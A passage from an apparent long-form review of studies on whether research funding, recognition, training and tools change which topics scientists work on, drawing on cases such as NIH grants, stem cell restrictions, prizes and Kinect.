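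It is also unclear what the newcomers gave up or whether they stayed. Some might otherwise have won other NIH grants and done similar work under a different heading, while others might have left their old field short of researchers. Since the count covers only four years, many awardees would still have been spending their first Alzheimer's grant when the count ended. To find out how many had really changed direction, researchers would have to follow them past the end of that grant and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed out.

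### Whether research follows need without a push

Alzheimer's was becoming more common as the population aged, so some scientists might have turned to it anyway. *Opportunities and Benefits as Determinants of the Direction of Scientific Research* (2011), by Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen, found that medical research follows changes in how common diseases are.

A disease can attract more research because more people have it, or because a new tool or discovery has made it easier to study. If the diseases that were spreading were also becoming easier to study, a simple comparison of publications with patient numbers would make scientists seem to respond to need when they were responding to opportunity. Bhattacharya and Packalen therefore used the text of biomedical publications to estimate the quality of research opportunities. After accounting for this, they found that research still responded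 to disease prevalence.

This counts against the idea that the direction of medical research is largely fixed, but it does not show that funding changes it. Congress may give more money to common diseases, but doctors also see more patients with them, companies expect larger markets for treatments, and students may have relatives who are ill. New scientists can also shift the balance between subjects even if no established scientist changes topic.

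This finding is a reason for caution about the Alzheimer's figures. If research tends to follow prevalence, part of the growth in dementia research would probably have happened under a flat budget. The same problem affects any funder that backs a subject whose importance is already becoming obvious. It will see researchers enter the field after its funding begins and be tempted to take credit for all of them, even though some might have come anyway.

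### What happened when the government withheld money

Restrictions on funding provide a test in the opposite direction. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from existing lines. A stem cell line is a population of cells that researchers can keep growing in the laboratory and share with other laboratories. Scientists could still legally work on newer lines, but they had to find other money and keep the work separate from anything the government paid for.

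In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern studied the results by counting the papers that cited the field's founding papers, since scientists who build on a discovery normally cite it. They compared citations from the United States with citations from abroad, and used comparable papers in other areas to estimate how much American work there would have been under a different policy.

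American researchers published 35–40% fewer papers on human embryonic stem cells than Furman and his colleagues would have expected. Most of the shortfall was in 2001–2003, and American research then recovered. Researchers at elite US institutions and those who worked with partners abroad led the recovery.

The government imposed the restriction on every American scientist at once, and scientists in other countries did not face it. Because nobody applied for it, the usual worry about selection is much weaker here. American output fell behind, which would be hard to explain if money had no influence on what researchers studied.

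However, the policy also discouraged research in ways other than removing money. Laboratories that wanted to use newer cell lines might need a second set of equipment, and they had to keep careful accounts to prove that no federal funds had gone into the work. Scientists also had reason to fear that politicians would tighten the rules further. The drop of 35–40% therefore reflects all of these deterrents, not just the loss of funding.

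The field was also very young. Scientists had first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, so hardly anyone had spent a career on them by 2001. The NIH had not yet awarded grants for such research, so American scientists lost funding they hoped for rather than funding they already had. Many of the missing papers would probably have come from people who decided not to enter the field. The stem cell case is therefore weak evidence about established specialists.

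The recovery also shows how researchers can get around a funder's restrictions. Elite institutions can draw on donors and endowments, and a foreign partner can do the restricted part of a project in a country that allows it. Californian voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, but the state's first grants went out only in 2006, when the recovery had already started. A funder that pays for most of a field can slow it down for a few years, but it has less influence over researchers who have other funding or partners abroad.

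### The reply from those who stress switching costs

The ARPA-E study matters most to sceptics who doubt that programmes can redirect established scientists cheaply, because it follows individual researchers. Their main objection is that it matches grant winners to controls on past work, which doesn't show what a scientist plans to do next.

The chemist who won the battery grant may have decided to work on batteries a year before she applied, hired a student who knew the subject and begun her first experiments. None of this would appear in her publications, because papers come out long after the work begins. Her control had the same publication record but no such plans. If she would have reached a similarity of 0.33 without the grant, then the grant raised it by only 0.02, and the comparison with her control overstates the effect by a factor of five. Checking that the two scientists were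 on similar paths before the grant would help, but it would detect only changes that had already appeared in print.

The same problem applies to the larger effect for ARPA-E. Its directors look for people who are willing to work on something new, and they may be good at finding those who were about to do so anyway. Scientists who apply to a general NSF call are more likely to be content with their present topic. These differences could produce the same ranking of programmes even if none of the grants changed anyone's choice of topic.

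Comparing winners with rejected applicants would be better, since both groups wanted to make the move. Goldstein et al. (2020) did this for startup companies that applied to ARPA-E and found that the winners later patented more. Researchers could do the same for academics, although the directors presumably chose the applicants they thought most likely to succeed. Myers's comparison of NIH winners and losers avoided that problem and still showed a temporary change of topic, so selection is unlikely to explain the entire ARPA-E effect.

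Some evidence suggests that the people who respond most are already close to the subject. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists* (Dugoua, 2025), a set of slides for a study of whether energy funding produces new scientists, cites Dugoua's earlier work with Todd Gerarden on inventors. They found that people new to clean technology responded less strongly to incentives than inventors who already worked on it. Those incentives came from energy prices, not grants, so the result applies only loosely to academics. The slides also note that economic models of energy policy often treat the total number of researchers as fixed. If that is roughly right in the short run, each scientist who moves into energy is one fewer in another field.

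Even if ARPA-E does find researchers who were ready to change topics, its money may still have mattered to them. A chemist can want to study batteries for years and never start, because she has no preliminary data and no review panel will take a risk on her. A programme that funds her has changed the direction of research, and has done so cheaply because she needed little persuading. Expanding the programme is harder, because the first hundred recruits are likely to be the easiest to persuade and the next hundred will probably cost more.

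## The view that fields change through newcomers

Every year some scientists retire and others begin their careers. A neglected subject can grow without any established scientist changing topic if enough of these newcomers choose it. A funder that takes this view would spend less on persuading specialists to switch topics and more on training students.

### Why newcomers should cost less

A student choosing a doctoral project doesn't have a laboratory to re-equip or a reputation to lose. In *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, Agarwal quotes researchers who surveyed young scientists in 2025 and concluded that these scientists have the "most career flexibility" and the "least sunk cost".

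In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, Romer (2001) argued that the US government had spent two decades subsidising research without asking where the extra researchers would come from. He proposed paying for training through fellowships for graduate students and grants to universities. His model was the creation of computer science as an academic discipline in the 1960s, which he considered a highly successful government policy. Romer wanted more scientists and engineers in total, so a funder that wanted to steer them towards a particular subject would also have to tie its fellowships to that subject.

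A second argument, from Freeman and Van Reenen's *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), is that a research project produces both findings, which anyone can use, and skills, which the researcher keeps after the grant ends. Suppose a project teaches a scientist something worth $20,000 a year to her later work. If she has 35 years of research left, the skill is worth $700,000 in total, but it is worth only $100,000 to a colleague who will retire in five. Freeman and Van Reenen conclude that agencies could favour the younger of two equally good applicants. The advantage disappears if the younger one soon leaves research.

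Some of the evidence already described counts against this view. New investigators made up a smaller share of applicants for the NIH's targeted grants than for its open ones, and Dugoua and Gerarden found that inventors new to clean technology responded less to incentives than those already working on it. Being able to change topics easily is little help to someone who can't yet compete for the money, and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorate) rarely apply for the NIH's standard grant. This suggests that funders should reach newcomers through training places and first jobs, since larger grants for heads of laboratories may not benefit them.

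### Who enters when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in biomedicine. It identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61.

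Azoulay and his co-authors took each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and found closely related papers with the text method that Myers also used. They treated each set of related papers as a subfield. For example, a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 72 related original research papers. For comparison, they built subfields in the same way around papers from the same journal and year by eminent scientists who were still alive.

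After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison. Everyone else published 8.6% more, which offset the collaborators' decline within five years. The new work was also unusually influential. Azoulay and his co-authors ranked each paper by its citations against all biomedical papers from the same year. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not grow.

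Most of these entrants had already published in other subfields. About half of the related papers came from authors who had never published in the subfield before, and only 1.24% came from scientists publishing their first paper anywhere. The second figure understates students' contribution, because the study counted papers by a student and an experienced supervisor as the supervisor's. Even so, the study is better evidence for recruiting outsiders than for recruiting young scientists. The entrants worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent research from elsewhere, so they could probably reuse much of what they already knew.

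Nobody offered the outsiders money to move into these subfields. Azoulay and colleagues think they had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Only three of the 452 scientists who died had recently sat on an NIH review panel and three had edited journals, so few of them could have blocked rivals directly. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% where the dead scientist had been one of the more highly cited in the group, and by a statistically uncertain 4% elsewhere. In the subfields of the most eminent scientists, outsiders' output showed no increase where former collaborators had served on NIH panels, though that estimate is also imprecise. A funder that asks a field's incumbents to review every proposal may therefore deter the outsiders it hopes to attract.

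The entrants' total output did not rise. Their papers in the new subfield replaced papers they would have written in others. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, and they warn that entry may work differently where research depends on expensive shared equipment, which insiders are likely to inherit, or where people work alone or in very small groups.

### When the US military withdrew its money

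Between 1945 and 1970 the US Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of university research, and the most important in the physical sciences and engineering. Under political pressure, the department cut this funding by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully restored it. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) traced what happened to the people and fields that had relied on that money.

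After the cuts to defence funding, universities ended up with fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Early-career scientists who had defence funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. They had entered their fields before the cuts, so the result is less open to the objection that grant winners were already planning to move. It shows that losing the money mattered, but it can't show that young scientists react more strongly than older ones, because it compares early-career scientists only with each other.

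Some of those who left became more likely to patent, which could have made the cuts look harmless or even useful at first. Gross and colleagues conclude that the withdrawal appears to have reduced innovation that drew on science in related technologies over the longer run, and that it narrowed the US lead in fields the military had supported. Defence patents that drew on science also increased at first in the most exposed technologies, then declined over a long period, while fewer PhDs entered the defence industry.

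American stem cell research recovered within a few years of the 2001 restrictions, partly because scientists found other funders and foreign partners. The military cuts were broader and reduced the number of people in training. Replacing students who never started takes longer than restoring a grant budget, which a funder can do in a year.

### Young scientists after the disruptions of 2025

The US government disrupted science funding again in early 2025. It froze most grants for a time, cancelled others, laid off staff at science agencies and tightened the vetting of foreign students. That March, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine for *Before the Exodus?* (2026). They asked respondents how likely they were to stay in academia and in the United States, and how they would have answered six months earlier.

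The Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* reports that the share of young researchers likely to stay in academia fell from 66% to 44%, and the share likely to stay in the country fell from 93% to 72%. The working paper's abstract gives the same 22-point fall for academia, but describes "barely half" as still likely to stay, which seems inconsistent with 44%.

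People who are upset may remember the past as rosier than it was. About a quarter of the respondents had answered a question about satisfaction with their PhD before the end of 2024, and their earlier answers showed no sign of this bias. That is reassuring, but it isn't a direct test of how well they remembered their career plans.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. The researchers contacted more than 13,000 people and only about 7% replied. Those most worried about their careers had the most reason to reply. If none of the others had changed their minds, the fall across the whole group would have been less than two points. The real fall was probably well above that, but 22 points may be too high. Sadun also told the Harvard Gazette that people don't always follow through on their stated intentions.

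Universities can reduce the number of newcomers by cutting doctoral admissions, before students make any choice. Agarwal reports a 15% decline in doctoral admissions at major US research universities, and AAU, an association of such universities, attributes cuts in admissions to declining and unpredictable federal funding. Some of the students who weren't admitted would never have found academic posts, and one expert quoted by Undark (2025) sees "a huge oversupply" of PhDs for those jobs. But Donna Ginther, who studies scientific labour markets at the University of Kansas, told the magazine that the immediate effect would be less science.

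### Why extra money raises pay first

A funder that wants more researchers this year has to hire existing ones. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, observed that most research spending goes to pay, and that the number of scientists responds little when pay rises. Much of any new public money therefore raises the wages of people already doing research.

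Romer expresses the point as an identity:

E = N × w

where E is spending, N is the number of researchers and w is their average pay. E can rise because N rises, because w rises, or both. Suppose a field employs 1,000 researchers at $100,000 each, and a funder increases total spending from $100 million to $120 million. The demand for researchers is then however many people $120 million will hire at the going rate. The supply depends on how many people higher pay attracts. If the elasticity of supply is 0, nobody new arrives. If it is 1, a 10% pay rise attracts 10% more researchers.

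| Elasticity of supply (invented) | Average pay | Researchers | Extra money spent on raises for the original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120,000 | 1,000 | $20 million |
| 1 | $109,500 | 1,095 | $9.5 million |
| 3 | $104,700 | 1,147 | $4.7 million |

The first row resembles the early years of an expansion, before new scientists have had time to train. The lower rows show what might happen later, as students attracted by higher pay graduate.

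Goolsbee found this pattern in US wage data. Government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to the article *rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, saw no such increase, so a general rise in technical pay is a less likely explanation. Goolsbee calculated that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30–50% too high because they leave out the effect on wages. Companies without public money also have to pay more for the same people, so they do less research.

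His result applies to whole occupations. A single topic can attract physicists from neighbouring topics long before new ones are trained, so its supply of researchers should be more elastic, though the neighbouring topics lose people. The raises may still be useful if they persuade students to enter the field, but students have to know about them. Romer had an assistant request application materials from 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and none supplied the distribution of their graduates' salaries, even after a follow-up request. Seven of ten business schools included salary information in their first reply.

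### What the NIH doubling did to young researchers

The US government nearly doubled the NIH's annual spending between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then almost stopped increasing it. By 2007 inflation had reduced the budget's purchasing power by roughly 7–11%, depending on the price index.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain why a surge like this is hard on people starting their careers. They treat the research workforce as a stock:

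K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t−1)

where K is the number of scientists, I is the number who enter that year and δ is the proportion who leave. Suppose a field has 10,000 scientists and 5% leave each year, so 500 entrants keep it steady. A funder wants 12,000. If it insists on getting there in two years, the field must take in 1,500 people in the first year and 1,550 in the second. After that it needs only 600 a year, and more than 60% of the entry-level places disappear. If the funder spreads the growth over ten years, entry rises gradually from 700 to 790 before falling to 600.

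Laboratories met the extra demand mainly by hiring postdocs, whose numbers grew rapidly while the number of principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories, barely changed. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born postdocs had earned their doctorates outside the United States. Recruiting abroad can ease a shortage of trained people, but it didn't create permanent posts for them. About three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs in the 1970s, but by the 2000s no more than 20–30% could expect a position in academic research.

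The people who had joined during the boom then competed for a shrinking number of grants. Applications from researchers seeking their first major NIH grant rose from 8,377 in 2003 to 9,399 in 2006, while awards to them fell from 1,720 to 1,384. Their success rate dropped from 20.5% to 14.7%. Experienced applicants' higher success rate fell by a similar proportion, from 35.1% to 23.6%.

It is unclear how much extra science the doubling produced. Freeman and Van Reenen note that US biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate, but nobody knows what would have happened without the money or whether the papers got better. They argue that a slower increase would have achieved more, because building five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as building one.

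### Cheap to attract, slow to train

Romer estimates that a student forgoes four to eight years of earnings to get a doctorate, and in biomedicine several years as a postdoc usually follow. The average age at which scientists won their first standard NIH grant rose from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005. Scientific American's *Young and Struggling in Science* gives an average of 43 for a first independent NIH grant in 2016. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute most of the rise to how laboratories had come to be organised, with older scientists in charge and younger ones working for them, rather than to the budget doubling.

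This delay makes newcomers less of a bargain than they first appear. At an assumed $400,000 to support one student through a doctorate, the $4 million that Myers estimated for moving a specialist would train ten students. If 20–30% of them found positions in academic research, the funder would gain two or three independent scientists, perhaps fifteen or twenty years later. It would also get the research they did in the meantime, and those who left for industry might still work on the subject. Training students could therefore be an excellent investment if the problem will last for decades, but a poor one if the funder needs answers in five years.

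Newcomers also depend on the specialists they are supposed to replace. In biomedicine, students and postdocs do most of the hands-on work, but senior scientists run the laboratories, and newcomers can't easily study a subject that none of those scientists will supervise. A funder entering a neglected field may have to persuade a few established scientists to move first, even if they are expensive, so that they can train the newcomers.

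Recruiting people who have finished their training in a related field is quicker than training students, and many alignment fellowships try to do this. Most of the scientists who entered subfields after a leading figure's death had already trained in a related field. They needed less time than students to become productive, but they had more to give up, and their old fields lost the work they would have done there.

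A funder has to keep paying long enough for the recruits to establish themselves, whichever group it chooses. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a small sum to each grant, which universities would save to support researchers when budgets stop growing. They admit that it is hard to predict how well this would work.

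## The view that recognition and curiosity outweigh money

Many students start a doctorate with little idea of what they will earn afterwards, and Romer found that graduate programmes seldom tell them. In *Scientific workforce*, Williams (2015) reports the economist Paula Stephan's argument that people make career decisions in science with little information because they love the subject.

People who choose a career this way may choose research topics the same way. In the rule V = F + R + E − C, recognition (R) and enjoyment (E) would then differ so much between topics that a change in funding (F) would rarely change which topic had the highest V. Funding would mainly sway researchers who already found the topic attractive. Economists call reasons other than pay nonpecuniary motives, and have tried to measure them by how much pay scientists give up.

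### The pay that scientists give up

If scientists value freedom, employers that offer it should be able to pay them less. A simple comparison of salaries can hide this, because the most able scientists tend to get the best offers of every kind. Suppose an outstanding biologist could earn $100,000 at a company that keeps its research secret, or $80,000 at one that lets her publish. An average biologist could earn $70,000 or $56,000. If the outstanding biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the average one takes the job that doesn't, the job with publishing pays $10,000 more, even though each biologist would earn 20% less by choosing to publish.

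In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern got round this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. In simplified form, the idea is

log w(i,j) = a(i) − b × s(j)

where w is the pay in offer j to person i, a is the level of pay that the person's ability commands, and s is how much scientific freedom the job allows. Subtracting one offer from another offer to the same person removes a, which nobody can observe directly. What remains shows b, the discount for freedom.

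Stern found that pay was lower in jobs that let scientists pursue some of their own research or encouraged them to publish. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) puts the difference at roughly 20–30% of salary. The difference remained when Stern left out offers from universities, so it isn't just the gap between university and company pay. However, it appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person.

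The discount may understate how much some scientists care about freedom, because the method covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job. Aghion and his co-authors imagine a population in which some scientists would give up their freedom for 25% more pay and the rest would not at any salary. The pay gap in the job market would be 25%, which would not measure how much the second group values freedom.

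The discount may also overstate the strength of nonfinancial motives. Publications help young scientists get better jobs later, so those who accept lower pay to publish may be investing in future income. Stern's comparison can't separate this motive from a love of science.

### How much the price varies between people

An average discount of 20–30% could mean that most scientists value freedom about equally, or that a few value it very highly and others hardly at all. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs and found that some were unwilling to give up publishing.

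In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in each of several industrial research jobs that differed only in how much publishing they allowed. The difference between a person's answers is the extra pay that person would require to give up publishing. This amount varied widely. Some respondents would give up publishing for no extra pay, and some seemed to regard it as a burden.

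This variation affects how much an employer has to pay. Suppose five scientists would want an extra $0, $0, $10,000, $30,000 and $80,000 a year to give up publishing. The average is $24,000, but a company that needs only two of them can pay nothing extra. If it needs four and pays them all the same, it must offer each of them $30,000. Similarly, a funder with an unfashionable topic may find a few researchers willing to study it for no extra money, but have to offer much more to recruit others.

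Sauermann and Roach found that more able scientists wanted more money to give up publishing because they valued it more, so the cheapest recruits may not be the best. They also found that scientists who saw publications mainly as a way to get ahead in the job market would give them up for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge; a higher salary makes up for a lost career advantage better than for a lost chance to contribute to a subject.

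These answers were to hypothetical questions, so respondents could exaggerate without consequence, whereas Stern used real offers. But the range of answers fits what is known about where people choose to work. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred jobs in industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary and access to resources. Nonpecuniary motives are therefore probably stronger among academics than among scientists in general. The same motives appear in parts of industry. According to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, high-ability graduates at startups earned roughly 20% less than their peers at established firms, and valued autonomy and the chance to work on new technology.

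### Academic freedom as part of the pay

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein built a theory of universities on the idea that scientists accept lower pay in return for freedom. In their model, a university promises scientists that they can decide how to pursue an idea. A company can't make that promise credibly, because its managers will direct scientists to whatever is most profitable.

A scientist who starts on a new idea discovers that she prefers one of two approaches. The practical approach may bring the idea a stage closer to a product. The alternative approach will not, though she may find it more interesting. Let α be the chance that she will prefer the practical approach, z the sum that would compensate her for having to use the approach she likes less, and R what she could earn outside science. Then

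university pay = R

company pay = R + (1 − α) × z

The company gets practical work every time, while the university gets it only a fraction α of the time. If practical work succeeds with probability p, and success is worth V, their expected returns are

company: p × V − R − (1 − α) × z

university: α × p × V − R

The company does better by choosing the research topics itself when p × V is greater than z. Otherwise, it does better by letting scientists choose and paying them less.

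Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that would be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages of research. Success at the last stage is worth the full $10 billion, but success at the first is worth only about $10 million if the chance of getting through the other nine is one in a thousand. The table uses the salaries from their example, $100,000 at a university and $200,000 at a company, with invented values of α = 0.8, z = $500,000 and p = 0.03.

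| Expected return per scientist | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Company | $100,000 | $299.8 million |
| University | $140,000 | $239.9 million |

At the last stage of research, salaries are trivial, and a scientist who switches to other work costs tens of millions of dollars in expected value. At the first stage, it is better to hire a scientist who accepts lower pay and has more freedom to choose what to work on. Companies would also tend to neglect more basic projects that branch off from their work, since these may be worth doing at university salaries but not at company ones.

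A targeted grant meant to steer academics resembles a bonus for university scientists who choose the practical approach. Aghion and his co-authors find that, in their model, such bonuses are generally not worth paying. The bonus must be large enough to persuade a reluctant scientist, but it also goes to scientists who would have chosen the practical approach anyway. With the values above, the university would have to offer $500,000 to get what a company gets for an extra $100,000.

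Real funders have more reason to try to influence scientists' choices with money, because they usually can't order anyone to do the work and because a grant pays for research as well as rewarding the researcher. The model also assumes that scientists value control, so it can explain why they might resist a funder's money but isn't evidence that they do.

### Credit for being first

Scientists who care about recognition have to consider what other scientists are doing, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that this can benefit science. His first example is the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured this theory in the 1770s, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. If all chemists had worked only on the theory that seemed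 most likely to be true, nobody would have developed its rival.

Suppose that ten scientists could try either of two ways to solve a problem. The first has a 60% chance of working and the second a 30% chance, however many people try each. Everyone who tries a method is equally likely to be the first to succeed with it. Scientists who back the better method will all choose the first, but those who want credit will also consider how many rivals they would have. If all ten choose the first method, each has a 6% chance of the credit, and any one of them could raise that to 30% by switching. They will keep switching until seven are working on the first method and three on the second, when nobody can gain by moving. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, this division raises the chance that at least one works from 60% to 72%.

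The philosopher Michael Strevens developed this argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to divide effort among research programmes, and thinks that giving the credit to the first discoverer is especially efficient in some situations, because society gains little when a second scientist makes the same discovery.

The example depends on scientists knowing how likely each method is to work and how many others are trying it. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that Kitcher's and Strevens's models behave quite differently when two key assumptions are slightly weakened. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg concludes that the models are not robust enough to show that credit for priority produces the best division of effort. They also do not rule out the crowding that Dasgupta and Maskin described. In the example,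 one scientist on each method would have been enough. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) also objects that the system discourages replication, because scientists get little credit for checking findings.

A neglected topic may attract scientists even without large grants, because each person who enters gets a bigger share of the credit. This works only if other scientists notice a success, and a topic that few people study may have a small audience.

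### Racing on the most important problems

Competition for credit also affects how scientists do their work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive includes scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure quality without relying on citations, which also depend on how important a protein is.

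In Hill and Stein's model, a project gets better the longer a scientist works on it, but each delay increases the risk that a rival will publish first. Important projects attract more rivals, so scientists stop work on them sooner. To test this, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would receive, using what was known about the protein before the project began. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

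The difficulty of working with promising proteins doesn't seem to fully explain why their structures are lower in quality. Hill and Stein found that quality fell less for structural genomics groups, though difficulty should have lowered it just as much for them. Scientists in these groups receive federal money to deposit a wide variety of structures and worry less about being first. Only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. In a survey experiment Hill and Stein ran, researchers in several fields said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks on a project if they believed it had more competition.

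Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, usually by doing a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these new experiments, at about $120,000 per structure, have cost $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971. Scientists may also fear being scooped more than they need to. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that the winners of races got more attention, but the losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

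The race results are good evidence that scientists respond to recognition, but the structural genomics groups are also an example of money influencing what scientists study. Their funder changed the reward for the work as well as the budget, by paying scientists to work on proteins that others had less reason to choose, in jobs where being first mattered less.

### What happens to a topic after a prize

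A funder can offer recognition directly by awarding a prize. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked the prizes to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines and matched each topic with five non-prizewinning topics from the same discipline. In the ten years before the award, the numbers of papers, citations and scientists grew at statistically indistinguishable rates in the two groups.

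The prizewinning and matched topics diverged after the award. Ten years later, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers and receiving 33% more citations. They also had 37% more new entrants and 47% more of their discipline's most cited scientists. Nearly half of the entrants were publishing for the first time, so the growth did not come only from established scientists changing topics. However, only about 60% of the prizewinning topics grew faster than their own matched topics.

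Prizes may have caused this growth because scientists took them as a sign that a topic was worth their time. In Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon finds study*, Uzzi said that a prize for recent research gives people a sense that a boom is coming. But the experts on prize committees may see the boom coming before they award the prize. A new method can excite everyone in a field before it has much effect on the number of papers, and matching topics on past papers and citations would miss that excitement.

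The timing somewhat supports the second explanation. The difference appears in the year after the award, when many of the new papers would have come from projects that began before it, which the prize could hardly have caused. The prize could still have contributed to the later growth, since the difference kept widening for a decade. Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as non-causal.

Their method of linking prizes to topics is also loose. They counted every topic on which the winner had already published at least ten papers, an average of about four topics per award. Some of these may have had little to do with the prize.

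More money from the NIH does not seem to explain the growth. Among 2,853 prizewinning topics with NIH funding, topics had received no more funding than their matched topics before the award, and their number of grants stayed roughly flat after it. The prize money did not make much difference either. Topics whose prize came with money had 1.9% more citation growth, but growth was much more strongly associated with how recent the winning research was. This is what one would expect if scientists were responding to the recognition or to the promise of the research rather than to the money.

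The extra papers still cost money, which may have come from other funders or from researchers' existing grants. A funder that sets up a prize in a field with few other sources of money should therefore expect less growth. A new prize also has no reputation of its own, so its committee can't count on other scientists to care who wins it.

Prizes may have the opposite effect on the winners. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that prizewinners tend to move on to new topics. Some may have stayed with a topic partly to gain recognition and, once they had gained it, felt free to follow their curiosity.

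### The reasons scientists give

For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists in different countries to find out why projects change between the award of a grant and publication. Almost all mentioned lucky accidents, and several said these came from failed experiments. They also credited collaborators, who bring new data and expertise, and one called collaborations "where a lot of the magic happens".

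Employers sometimes decided what scientists worked on. Several interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to COVID. Researchers working on diseases of poorer countries could have fewer options because they lacked staff or the chemicals they needed. Coburn concludes that a funder who wants to change the direction of research will probably have to do more than set aside money for a problem.

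These accounts support only part of the view that curiosity outweighs money. Scientists who change direction after a failed experiment or a chance meeting are following an opportunity, and they might not have chosen the new topic for its own sake. Twenty-one interviews are also too few to show how common each reason is. Scientists may prefer to remember being curious rather than short of money. The scientists Coburn asked about changes during a project had already secured a grant for it.

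### When nobody will pay for a favourite topic

A biologist willing to take a 25% pay cut to study a rare parasite still needs a laboratory. Aghion and his co-authors assume in their model that scientists have no funds of their own, so an employer must pay for the research even when scientists accept lower wages in exchange for freedom. Many of the people Coburn interviewed said they had been able to change direction because their funding gave them a "protected space". American scientists were presumably as curious about embryonic stem cells after the funding restrictions of 2001 as before, yet they published far fewer papers on them than expected.

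Scientists may therefore treat funding as a condition that a topic has to meet before they consider how much they like it. In place of the earlier rule, a researcher would choose the topic with the highest value of

R + E − C

among those for which F is at least K, the cost of doing the research. Suppose that a scientist values her favourite topic at 300, her current one at 250 and a funder's topic at 150, and that only the last two have enough funding. If the funder doubles its grants, she will stay where she is. If another funder starts to support her favourite topic, she will move to it at once without any premium. And if her current topic loses its funding, she will take the one she values at 150.

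A funding threshold would explain why scientists seem unmoved by larger grants but react strongly when money disappears. It also fits Myers's finding that the scientists most likely to answer a funding call were those whose work was already closest to it. A strict threshold is too simple, because Myers also found that larger budgets attracted more applicants. But if the idea is roughly right, a funder would gain more by paying the full cost of a topic that some researchers already want to study than by outbidding other funders to draw researchers away from topics they prefer. It could look for these willing researchers among people whose proposals on the subject had failed elsewhere. Once it had funded them, it would have to start paying to persuade others to switch topics.

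## The view that tools, data and computing power choose the topic

A funder can make work on a topic cheaper for everyone by improving access to a tool, instead of giving researchers money to study that topic. Supporters of this approach think researchers mostly study what their tools make feasible, so better access should redirect them for less money than larger grants would. Their best evidence comes from two cases in which a research tool suddenly became much easier to get.

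### A video game accessory in the laboratory

In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a $150 add-on for its Xbox console that let people control games by moving their bodies. Computer scientists who studied motion sensing had been using 3D cameras that cost $10,000–20,000 and writing their own software to interpret the images. Kinect did much of this interpretation automatically. A week after the launch, a Spanish student wrote a free program that let ordinary computers read its data. Microsoft hadn't planned this and at first opposed it.

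Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used the surprise launch of Kinect to test whether a new tool changes what people study. They took papers in computer science and electrical engineering from the four years before the launch and the four years after it. One group of about 12,500 researchers had already published on motion sensing, and another of about 9,600 began to do so only after the launch. They matched both groups with other researchers who had similar records before Kinect, and used software to sort the papers into about 50 topics.

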